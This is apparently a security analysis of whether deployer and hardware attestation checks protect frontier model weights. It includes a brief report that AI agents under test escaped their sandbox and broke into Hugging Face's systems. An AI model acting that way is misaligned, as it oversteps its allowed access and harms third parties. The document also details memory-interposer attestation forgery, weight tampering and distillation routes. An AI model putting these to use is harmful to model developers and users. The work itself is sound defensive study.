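In October 2025, the WireTap researchers extended their attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, using equipment they built for under $1,000 (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, later a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy). To test the common argument that such attacks need a well-funded laboratory, they bought outdated measuring instruments second-hand and assembled the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

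The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account in which the attack takes three minutes. That time can't include building the equipment or learning to use it.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6. On Intel machines, the researchers extracted a key that let them sign false reports for both SGX and TDX. These machines had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a verifier that required the latest security updates would still have accepted the reports. On AMD machines, they recovered signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine.

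They then ran AI software outside any trusted execution environment and passed NVIDIA's attestation without breaking an NVIDIA chip. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and used the stolen Intel key to forge the processor's half of the evidence. Including the GPU's token in the data that the processor signs, as PAL\*M does, wouldn't prevent this, because someone with the processor's key can sign data that includes any GPU's token.

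An attacker may be able to steal a key without forging anything. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain whose machines all share one master key and whose currency had a market value of $57 million. They read a private key from the protected program on a single machine and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking the attestation system. The key to a model's weights is a similar target if many servers share it. This is another reason to encrypt the weights with a different key for each hosting partner, although a partner's own servers would still share one.

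### DDRop

TEE.fail's second-hand instruments were bulky and too slow for DDR5, so the attacker had to slow the server's memory down, which made the attack easier to notice. De Meulemeester and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Battering RAM, solved both problems with a compact board that runs at the memory's full speed.

The board drops selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps working with old data that the attacker has chosen. The $159 covers the parts for one complete system if the attacker builds ten, but not assembly or the research behind the design. Installing the board takes minutes, and an attacker who controls the server's software can then do everything else remotely.

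On Intel TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine with software of their choice and replaced its measurement with that of an approved program. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. TDX's optional, stronger memory protection mode stops the attacker from reading other people's virtual machines this way, but it doesn't stop this forgery. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's technology as more limited.

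This is about the worst possible result for the model owner in the running case. The national cloud company could start a modified serving program on one of its enrolled servers and give it the approved program's measurement. The chip would be genuine and on the list, the measurement would match, and the deployer proof would be valid, so the key broker would send the key to the modified program. The company could then save the unencrypted weights.

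The researchers are also publishing the board designs, firmware and attack code, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Developing the first working attack took specialists from three universities and Google, whereas the next attacker needs an engineer who can follow their instructions and adapt them to a particular server.

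### What Intel and AMD promise

Neither company disputes these results, but both say their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing a 2021 paper in which it had said that its server memory encryption offers only limited protection against someone with physical access. It declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier normally given to a security flaw, and said that TEE.fail didn't change its position. AMD ruled out any mitigation for TEE.fail for the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

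AMD made an exception in December 2025, when it released updates for an attack that could let someone with physical access run code on the processor's security chip. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack as outside the threat model and the fixes as an additional layer of defence. Updates can fix faulty firmware but can't replace the circuits that encrypt memory, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't change those circuits by updating the processor's internal code. Servers already in use will therefore probably remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

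Schneier, a security writer, objects that physical access is exactly what this technology is supposed to guard against. Cloud customers use it because they don't want to trust the cloud company, which has the machines. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, these customers distrust the company as the operator of the server's software but have to trust it not to attack the hardware.

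That division makes some sense for a large cloud platform. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack because someone has to install the interposer by hand. A technician would have to get past colleagues, cameras and access records to do it. But at the national cloud company, the guards and cameras belong to the organisation the model owner is worried about. Intel and AMD's exclusion therefore covers the dishonest operator almost exactly, so a model owner who relies on the hardware check against that threat is relying on protection the vendors don't offer.

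The WireTap team recommends encryption that doesn't repeat its output, more randomness in each encrypted block and faster memory connections, SecurityWeek reports. DDRop already works at full DDR5 speed, so faster connections would mainly hinder attackers with older instruments. Intel recommends an integrity mode on its newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM, but DDRop's forgery gets around this stronger mode.

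Chuang and colleagues also suggest location checks and lists of approved processors, and say that several blockchain projects are adopting them. Intel similarly advises customers that a server's owner can show which machines it controls by identifying their certificates. These measures do little against a company that opens an enrolled server in its own building. To guard against that, the model owner would need seals on the machines or unannounced inspections for boards that shouldn't be there.

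### Attacks that never touch the machine

Software-only attacks don't require a visit to the data centre, an interposer or an accomplice inside. Researchers have found several such attacks on protected virtual machines since late 2025. Most require the attacker to already control the host machine's software, as a dishonest operator or a successful intruder would.

In October 2025, ETH Zurich researchers disclosed RMPocalypse, an attack that exploited a gap in AMD's protection of the table that records which memory belongs to which virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a single write to that table could undermine the protection. AMD released fixes.

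In January 2026, researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center disclosed StackWarp, a flaw that affects five generations of AMD processors. *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a malicious host can use it to run code inside a protected virtual machine and recover a private key from one faulty signature. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and had released most of the fixes in July and October 2025.

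Fabricked is closest to DDRop in its consequences. A malicious host uses altered startup firmware to stop AMD's protection from being set up properly, while the processor reports that setup succeeded. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack succeeded every time, could read and change protected memory, and could forge attestation reports. ETH Zurich told AMD about it in August 2025 and made it public in April 2026. AMD has issued firmware updates for three generations of processors.

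Intel's products have had such problems too. In April 2026, a team from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google described TDXRay, which lets a malicious host infer sensitive data by watching how a protected program uses shared parts of the processor. Intel says in *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers can prevent this by following its guidelines. A model owner therefore needs a serving program whose pattern of memory use doesn't reveal the key.

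None of these reports includes a price. The attacker needs no equipment beyond the server itself, so the expense is mostly the labor of people who understand processors at this level. Unlike the interposers, most of these attacks have a fix, and a key broker can refuse any machine whose attestation shows old firmware. Fixes and firmware checks protect the model owner only against reported flaws. An attacker who had found Fabricked before August 2025 could have used it against fully updated machines until AMD learned of the flaw and corrected it.

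Other attacks exploit the way two computers use the chip's report, without tampering with the chip itself. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described work on diversion attacks led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. In these attacks, a user's software verifies a genuine server, but the attacker redirects the connection so that the software encrypts its data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects real products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

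The launch exchange described earlier should be less exposed, because the broker checks the chip against a list and encrypts the weights' key to a temporary key that the hardware has signed. Diverting the connection wouldn't be enough to let another machine read the reply. But engineers presumably thought the same about some of the seven methods, so a developer should have the exact protocol formally verified before trusting it with the weights.

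### Eclypsium and the computers around the computer

A modern AI server contains several smaller computers. A baseboard management controller lets administrators restart and repair the server remotely, and a data processing unit (DPU) handles its network traffic. Either may be able to reach the main machine's memory.

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium showed CNN that an attacker could go on from there to alter a model's weights in memory on an NVIDIA platform. According to CNN's report, carried by Scripps News, one altered model greatly overstated the probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and another told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no sign of it.

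The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach the DPU or the management controller, and someone must have switched off certain security settings. NVIDIA said it found nothing in the scenarios that was new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effect depends on how customers configure them. Two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, called the attacks fundamentally the same as earlier direct memory access attacks.

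CNN's report shows that a hardware check has to confirm the relevant memory protections. Otherwise, a server with a genuine processor and GPU could still expose its weights to a neighbouring chip. CNN didn't report that Eclypsium defeated a trusted execution environment or passed attestation with altered weights, so this isn't evidence that the check fails when all the protections are switched on. The DPU's own protection isn't reliable. In a 2026 conference talk, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov demonstrated a way around secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField 3 DPU and used the DPU to attack its host's memory.

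Eclypsium changed the weights instead of stealing them, but an attacker who can modify memory this way can also read it. Stealing a whole frontier model would mean moving about a terabyte of data, which someone watching the network might notice.

### Stolen keys and fraudulent accounts

The best-documented cases of attackers defeating deployer-type checks concern people who wanted answers from a model, and who never had access to its weights.

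In January 2025, Microsoft made public a lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. The next month it named four alleged members, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said the group had collected exposed customer credentials from public sources and used them to access AI services, including Azure OpenAI. The group then resold access with instructions for producing content that the services prohibit, including sexual images of celebrities.

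Microsoft hasn't published what the group spent. Exposed credentials can cost almost nothing to find, because people accidentally leave them in published code. The credentials in this case included API keys, which are strings of characters that work for anyone who has them. A hosting company's signing key would be much harder to find this way if it stayed in a hardware device, so this case is only weak evidence of what it would cost to defeat the signed requests in the two-check design.

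In February 2026, Anthropic described a larger operation, accusing three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, or roughly 670 per account. The alleged aim was distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. Anthropic said that some of the access came through resellers, and that one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. These are Anthropic's figures, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

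Opening thousands of accounts works against a service that accepts millions of customers and checks most of them automatically. It wouldn't work against a developer with ten hosting partners, because the developer can visit each one and would notice an eleventh. However, an impostor who wants the weights has to succeed only once.

The resellers are a better guide to the hosting case because they put themselves between the developer and the model's actual users, as a dishonest hosting company would if it sold access to customers that its contract excludes. Anthropic could find the resellers because every request reached its own servers, where it could look for suspicious patterns. With the national cloud company, requests would stay in the company's data centre.

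A front company that wanted to host weights would also need a data centre that could pass an inspection. A single eight-GPU server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the expense would deter a small criminal group, but a state or an established cloud business might already own everything it needed. An attacker could instead buy a company that the developer had already approved, or bribe the officers who sign its requests. No public source gives a price for any of these methods when the target is a frontier model.

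### The requirements side by side

The published attacks differ widely in what they require. In this table, "host control" means control of the software that runs the server outside the trusted execution environment.

| Attack | Money | Skill and access | Physical presence | Time | Risk of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Electronics; host control | Yes | No figure | Low in software; the board is visible |
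| WireTap | About $1,000 | Basic electrical tools; host control | Yes | Key within 45 minutes | Higher, because memory slows down |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Hobbyist electronics; host control | Yes | Three minutes, once prepared | Higher, because memory slows down |
| DDRop | $159 in parts | Published designs; host control | One brief visit | Minutes to install | Low in software; the board is visible |
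| Fabricked | No known price | Expert knowledge of firmware; host control | No | No figure | Low until the verifier requires the update |
| Eclypsium's attack | No known price | Some technical knowledge; access to the right network | No | Under a minute | Low for users |
| Stolen Azure OpenAI keys | No known price | Finding exposed credentials | No | No figure | High once misuse begins on Microsoft's servers |
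| Fraudulent Claude accounts | No known price | Organising thousands of accounts | No | No figure | High at this scale |
| Taking over or imitating an approved host | No known price | Bribery, intrusion or a credible company | Probably | No figure | Unknown |

The prices in the first four rows are only a small part of an outsider's total cost, because he would also have to get into a guarded building, reach the right server and take over its software. The national cloud company already has the building and controls the host. It would only have to pay for the parts and an engineer, and risk damage to its business if an inspector finds the board.

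## How much harder do two checks make misuse than one?

A second check makes it considerably harder for an outsider to get a frontier model's weights. It adds much less against an approved company that owns its machines, and nothing against misuse that never requires the decryption key. The argument for having both checks has four premises:

1. Each check stops attacks that the other misses.
2. An attacker has to pass both checks.
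3. Attackers who pass one check aren't much more likely than others to pass the second.
4. The attacker has no cheaper way to do the same harm.

The first two are mostly true of outsiders. The third fails for the national cloud company, and the fourth often fails for everyone.

### Which check stops which threat

| Threat | Deployer check | Hardware check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider copies the encrypted weights and asks for the key | Stops it | Stops it |
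| An outsider steals the company's signing key and uses his own servers | Misses it | Stops it if the broker accepts only enrolled chips |
| An unapproved company buys genuine machines and runs the approved software | Stops it | Misses it unless the broker accepts only enrolled chips |
| An intruder takes over the host software on an approved server | May stop it if the company signs only planned launches | Stops it unless he can defeat the trusted execution environment |
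| The approved company opens its own servers to copy the weights | Misses it | May miss it, because vendors exclude physical attacks |
| The approved company resells access | Misses it | Misses it unless the serving program restricts customers |
| Someone corrupts the key broker's administrator | Misses it | Misses it |
| A thief takes an unencrypted backup from the developer | Misses it | Misses it |
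| A user asks an approved service for help with a crime | Misses it | Misses it |
| A competitor trains its own model on the answers | Misses it | Misses it |
| The model itself does harm while running on approved machines | Misses it | Misses it |
| The attacker uses an open-weight model instead | Misses it | Misses it |

The best argument for using both checks is that a developer with only the deployer check would be exposed to stolen credentials, and one with only the hardware check would be exposed to unapproved buyers. But if the hardware check uses a list of enrolled chips, it also stops unapproved buyers, so the deployer check is useful mainly after a change such as a sale or an expired licence.

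Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, show how to set an upper limit on the remaining risk. For each type of attack, two checks together let through no larger a share of attacks than the better check would alone. The developer can multiply that share by how common the attack is, then add up the results for all types. Strengthening one check against attacks that the other already stops lowers this total very little. Most of the remaining risk comes from common attacks that both checks miss.

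Whether an attacker must pass both checks depends on the attacker's goal. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) examines an electric motor whose controller communicates over three encrypted channels. An attacker needs the keys to two channels to forge a command, but only one key to eavesdrop. Extra channels protect against accidental faults but give an eavesdropper more lines to tap. Similarly, each server that has decrypted a model gives a thief another place to steal the weights. An attacker must pass both checks to get the key from the broker, but can steal the decrypted weights by breaking into any one of those servers.

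### Two probabilities and the link between them

Let D be the event that an attacker passes the deployer check, and H the event that he passes the hardware check. The chance that he passes both is:

```
P(D and H) = P(D) × P(H given D)
```

P(H given D) is the chance of passing the hardware check among attackers who have passed the deployer check. Suppose that P(D) is 0.1 and P(H) is 0.05 across all attempts. (These figures are invented.) If the failures are independent, P(H given D) is also 0.05. If attackers who pass the deployer check are much better than average at passing the hardware check, it could be as high as 0.5:

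```
independent failures:  0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005
linked failures:       0.1 × 0.5  = 0.05
```

Out of 1,000 attempts, 5 succeed in the first case and 50 in the second. The hardware check alone would also let 50 through, so in the second case the deployer check stops no additional attempts.

Failures can be linked in this way even if the two checks share no staff, software or equipment. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attempts come from outsiders who always fail both checks. The other 100 come from approved companies, which always pass the deployer check and pass the hardware check half the time. Then 100 attempts pass the deployer check, 50 pass the hardware check, and those 50 pass both.

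Now suppose that 100 attempts come from people with stolen credentials, who pass only the deployer check, and 50 from people with doctored machines, who pass only the hardware check. Each check's pass rate is the same as before, but nobody passes both. A developer that knows only those two rates can't tell whether the two checks together would let through 50 attempts or none.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about pairs of intrusion detection systems, which watch for attacks on a network, but their formula applies to any two defences:

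```
P(both fail) = Q1 × Q2 + covariance
```

Q1 and Q2 are each defence's average chance of missing an attack. The covariance is positive when the two defences tend to miss the same attacks. In the linked example it is 0.045, nine times the product of the two averages. Littlewood and Strigini note that the covariance was also much larger than the product in some experiments with software.

Two defences that each fail once in a thousand attempts would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, such claims of independence are rarely if ever correct. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini likewise found in a review, *Modelling software design diversity*, that different versions of a program don't fail independently. In experiments, however, systems built from several versions were still much more reliable on average than single versions.

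The gap between the chance of total failure when failures are independent and when they are perfectly correlated grows with the number of defences. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten AI safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

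### How one event could defeat both checks

The two checks differ more than two versions of a program do, because one relies on company records and signatures and the other on a key inside a chip. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for defences that designers choose so that each is especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the other. The two checks fit this description for stolen credentials, since a thief with the company's signing key still lacks an enrolled server.

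Shared software could undo some of that difference. If the developer uses the same code to read certificates in both verifiers, a bug in that code could let an attacker forge both proofs. Asking an AI system to write two separate versions may not solve this. In an experiment described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five AI coding agents, running on 23 different models, write 48 versions of a program from a classic study of software reliability. They found substantial common-mode failure, in which different versions go wrong in the same circumstances.

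The people running the checks can also make them less independent. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards can make a site less secure, partly because each guard may work less carefully when relying on the others. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Similarly, a developer's staff could look less closely at a company's owners because they expect the hardware to protect the weights anyway.

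Deliberate attackers look for weaknesses that the defences share, whereas no one chooses the weak point in an accident. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent layers of defence for general-purpose AI, but says this approach is unlikely to be sufficient on its own because it focuses on preventing accidents.

The evidence on how often both checks would fail together is poor. Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop tested the hardware check, while the fraudulent accounts at Anthropic and the stolen keys at Microsoft involved account checks. None of these provides an estimate of P(H given D), the probability that the hardware check fails given that the deployer check has failed, which is needed to measure the joint effect.

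Littlewood and Strigini found that tests of intrusion detection systems often reported only average performance, and they recommended reporting results separately for each type of attack. A test of the two checks could follow that advice by giving one team a stolen company key, another genuine but unapproved machines, and a third free access to an approved company's server room. The third team's results would probably be the most informative.

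### The cheapest route

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a way to compare an attacker's options. The analyst draws a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. If the attacker can choose between alternatives, the cost is that of the cheapest one. If he has to complete several steps, their costs are added together.

Suppose, with invented prices, that deceiving the deployer check costs $30,000, defeating the hardware check costs $200,000, and corrupting the broker's administrator costs $120,000. The administrator can release the key without either check.

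```
deployer check alone:  min($30,000, $120,000)            = $30,000
hardware check alone:  min($200,000, $120,000)           = $120,000
both checks:           min($30,000 + $200,000, $120,000) = $120,000
```

Adding the hardware check to the deployer check raises the attacker's cost from $30,000 to $120,000, not to $230,000. Even if the developer doubled the cost of defeating the hardware check, the total would stay at $120,000, because the attacker would still bribe the administrator.

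The order in which the developer adds the checks also matters. At these prices, a developer that already had the hardware check would gain nothing by adding the deployer check next. It would do better to split the key between two organisations first. If bribing an administrator costs $120,000 at each organisation, bribing both costs $240,000. Adding the deployer check would then raise the attacker's cost, because the cheapest route would be to pass both checks for $230,000.

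Schneier gives the example of a safe whose owner will reveal the combination for $20,000. If paying the owner better raises the bribe he would accept to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can instead hire thugs for that amount to threaten him.

Prices also depend on the attacker. Schneier recommends considering each attacker's skill, access, money and willingness to take risks. A criminal group might accept a chance of prison that would deter an established cloud company, but the company already has access to its own building. Adding the two prices assumes that the attacker has to pay for both steps separately. An approved company has already passed the deployer check honestly, so that step costs it nothing.

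### When the company owns the machines

The national cloud company is the hardest case for the argument. If its board decides to copy the weights, or its government orders it to, the company passes the deployer check automatically. That leaves only the hardware check, which physical attacks such as DDRop can defeat.

P(D) in the probability formula is 1 for this company, so its chance of passing both checks equals its chance of passing the hardware check. Because of one decision, the first check no longer stops the company, and the company has every opportunity to attack the second.

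The developer can still use the deployer check to reject companies that seem likely to turn dishonest. This reduces how often approved hosts try to take the weights, but not how likely an attempt is to succeed. It also requires the developer to predict how a company will behave for as long as it hosts the model, which is difficult because company registers and passports are better evidence of who owns a company now than of what its government will demand in two years.

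Every additional host increases the risk, because a single leak is enough. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the developer approves ten companies, each company has a 2% chance per year of trying to copy the weights, and half of those that try succeed. Each company then has a 1% chance per year of getting an unencrypted copy. If the companies act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

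The developer can make the third premise more realistic by separating the deployer from the operator. The national cloud company could keep its customers and signing key while an unrelated company ran the machines in a building that the cloud company's staff could not enter. A dishonest deployer would then need an accomplice with physical access, and a dishonest operator would need the deployer's signature to start an unplanned launch. This would limit what one bribed technician could do, but an operator could still attack a server that had already loaded the model, and a government with power over both companies could give orders to both.

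This arrangement conflicts with the reason many countries want a national cloud, which is to keep control of the machines. A developer may therefore have to rely more on inspections and accept that the two checks aren't independent.

### Misuse that passes both checks

Neither check examines what an approved company asks a model to do, so the company can misuse the model without copying its weights. Its staff could ask the model to plan a cyberattack or identify a government's critics, using the same servers and software that serve a hospital.

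Neither check would catch a harmful user at an honest company, such as a hospital employee who asks for help making a poison, even if it were repeated. The company's identity and the server's measurements are the same as for a harmless request.

Both checks also miss distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million such exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese companies, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026).

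In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said six named companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The companies allegedly spread their requests across developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one.

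OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation in which people extracted a model's protected reasoning, the intermediate work that OpenAI withholds from users. They manipulated their interactions with the model and didn't break its encryption or get into a database, so stronger encryption wouldn't have prevented the extraction.

*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), an individual's unfinished proposal to the IETF, discusses a requester who has the right identity and an attested machine but isn't entitled to the amount or type of information requested. The proposed system would count how much sensitive internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, has left the protected environment, and would refuse further releases once an allowance runs out. Das doesn't claim that it would stop distillation from ordinary answers, because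 a customer who is allowed to read those answers can still train on them.

Developers have had some success by watching for suspicious requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. This is Anthropic's estimate of its own defences, and it applies to a service whose traffic the company can observe.

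A dishonest host would be harder to stop. The national cloud company could query the model on its own servers, without fake accounts, proxies or a charge for each answer. Assuming 50,000 tokens per second in total and 1,000 tokens per answer, the 64 GPUs in the sample licence could generate 16 million answers in less than four days. The serving program could cap usage, but the cap would have to be high enough for a whole country's ministries, hospitals and firms.

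The model itself can also cause harm from approved machines. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *The Age of Autonomous Attacks is Here*, a post by the security vendor Flare, says the agents used credentials and previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI was running its own model, so a deployer check would have approved the company, and attesting the servers wouldn't have shown what the agents were going to do. A trusted execution environment also doesn't prevent the program inside it from attacking other computers if it has a network connection.

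### Switching to an open-weight model

An attacker who can't get a closed model may be able to use an open-weight one, which anyone can download. The attacker then needs enough computing power to run the model, but not the broker's key or anyone's approval. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that safeguards run by a model's provider are "no longer universally enforceable" for open-weight models (Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*).

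How much he loses by switching depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The latest estimate for cyber capabilities comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. On 16 October 2026, the research group reported that GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its broader index of capabilities.

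The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result by testing models itself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its tests covered individual skills, such as finding flaws in software, and simulated attacks on whole networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but usually complied when the testers tried again.

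Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This may be because some open models were trained on the public questions, so the real gap could be wider than popular benchmarks suggest.

The lag is also an average, and a few closed models may be further ahead on the most dangerous tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models, although it was probably the best open-weight model at release. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

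For many attacks, though, a slightly older model is capable enough. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Someone who only wants to do that has no reason to spend $120,000, or any large sum, bribing a key broker's administrator.

The two checks restrict access to capabilities that the best closed models have and open-weight models lack, so their value against misuse shrinks as open-weight models catch up. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that this progress makes the debate over access to closed models irrelevant, but that goes too far while the best closed models can still do things that open ones can't.

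Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may be helping other developers catch up with US models faster. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, is among the companies that the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse of distilling US models. The agencies say this significantly shortens the companies' development time, although nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the lag it has removed. If the effect is large, a developer could keep its weights perfectly secure and still lose much of its lead through the answers it sells.

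### Attribution, revocation and time

Supporters of the checks can accept all of this and still argue that the checks help a developer find out who misused a model, cut off their access and delay them.

Anthropic linked the distillation campaigns to particular companies partly through IP addresses and other details of the requests. A developer whose model runs at the national cloud company wouldn't have those details, but it would have a signed record of which company requested the key, when, and for which chips. If an unencrypted copy of the weights turned up elsewhere, this record would narrow the search to the companies that had received the model. The record wouldn't identify the employee who took the weights, and a forged attestation or a stolen signing key could lead investigators to the wrong company.

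Revocation should also work better against hosts than against ordinary accounts. Anthropic said that when it banned one fraudulent account, another took its place. A hosting company can't return as quickly under a new name, because it would need another data centre and another inspection. Refusing to renew a host's lease does nothing about copies it has already taken, but it stops an honest company's compromised servers from running the model indefinitely. By contrast, AISI says developers of open-weight models permanently lose the ability to control who has access or withdraw the model.

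Even a temporary delay can be valuable. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses. Suppose a developer releases a closed model on 1 January and an open-weight model matches it on 1 July. If a thief takes the closed model's weights on 1 March and removes its safeguards, defenders have had two months to prepare instead of six. If the checks delay him until August, the theft gives him little that he couldn't already download, at least for the tasks on which the open model matches the closed one.

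## What new points of failure do the checks add?

If the national cloud company held an unencrypted copy of the weights, it could restart its servers at any time. Under the two-check design, a restart also requires the key broker, the attestation verification service and the company's own signing service to be working. A fault in any of these services can keep a hospital from using a model that the company is authorized to serve. Other faults let an attacker in. The two kinds of fault need separate treatment because fixing one often makes the other worse.

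### Downtime from three required services

Suppose each of the three services is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently. A year has 8,760 hours:

```
one service:     0.1% × 8,760 hours = about 9 hours of interruption a year
three services:  0.999³ = 99.7%
                 0.3% × 8,760 hours = about 26 hours of interruption a year
```

Whether the three services fail independently matters much less here than it does for protection. Total downtime would still be about 26 hours if they never failed at the same time, and would drop to 9 if they always failed together.

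Users would lose the model for far less than 26 hours, because a server needs the three services only when it starts or renews its lease. Between those times, it keeps the key and the weights in memory and can answer prompts without contacting anyone. The sample licence allows 64 GPUs, or eight servers. If the company restarts each server once a month, that makes 96 restarts a year, each with a 0.3% chance of happening during an interruption. About one restart every three and a half years would fail, and the company would lose an eighth of its capacity until the missing service came back. The company could also postpone most restarts.

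The checks become a serious problem when many servers restart together. A power cut wipes the key from every server in the building, and none of them can load the model again until all three services are working. Automatic restarts could do similar damage. If a monitoring program restarted every model server that couldn't reach the broker, it would erase keys that would have stayed valid for hours. SecureAuth's *Cloud Services Issue*, the company's account of a brief fault that spread across its authentication platform, lists a change to health checks as one remedy, so that minor failures no longer trigger restarts.

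### Lease length and revocation delay

A server that renews a 24-hour lease at the halfway point still has 12 hours left when it first requests an extension, so it can keep running through a 12-hour outage that begins just before the renewal. But a revocation can take up to 24 hours, the full length of the lease, to take effect.

| Lease | Time between renewals | Outage that every running server survives | Longest a revoked company can continue |
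| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 7 days |

Renewing a 24-hour lease every hour instead of every 12 hours nearly doubles the outage a server can survive, without lengthening the revocation delay. A server at an honest company is also notified of a revocation within an hour and can stop then. However, the broker has to be online all the time and handle twelve times as many renewals.

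The server can keep running through a broker outage for no longer than the revocation delay, however often it renews. A missing reply looks the same whether the broker is down or the company is blocking messages, so a dishonest company can block them and use the model after approval is revoked, for as long as the serving program runs without a reply.

### Outages at authorisation and certificate services

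Nobody has run a broker of this kind for frontier weights long enough to publish an outage record. The closest evidence comes from cloud services that must approve a request before it can proceed.

One such point of failure is Google's Service Control, which helps check that each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 12 June 2025 it crashed in every region. The incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, traces the crash to code added two weeks earlier. Engineers had rolled the code out region by region, but it ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, so the rollout never tested it. On 12 June someone entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the new code crashed wherever it read the blanks. Willison (2025) quotes the same explanation from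 the report.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40. In the largest regions, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because restarting copies of Service Control queried the same database at once and overloaded it. The copies lacked a standard safeguard, which is to wait a random and increasing time before each retry. Servers waiting for a key broker to recover would need that safeguard too. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the wider effects lasted over seven hours.

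btw.media's *One policy every region* cites Google's statement that the primary failure did not directly affect existing infrastructure and streaming resources, although identity management, storage and many other products returned errors. A key broker outage would likewise leave some servers running and stop others, depending on how much time remained on their leases. If the national cloud company's broker had depended on Service Control, 24-hour leases renewed halfway through would have outlasted the incident, while servers on one-hour leases would probably have started deleting their weights before Google finished the repair.

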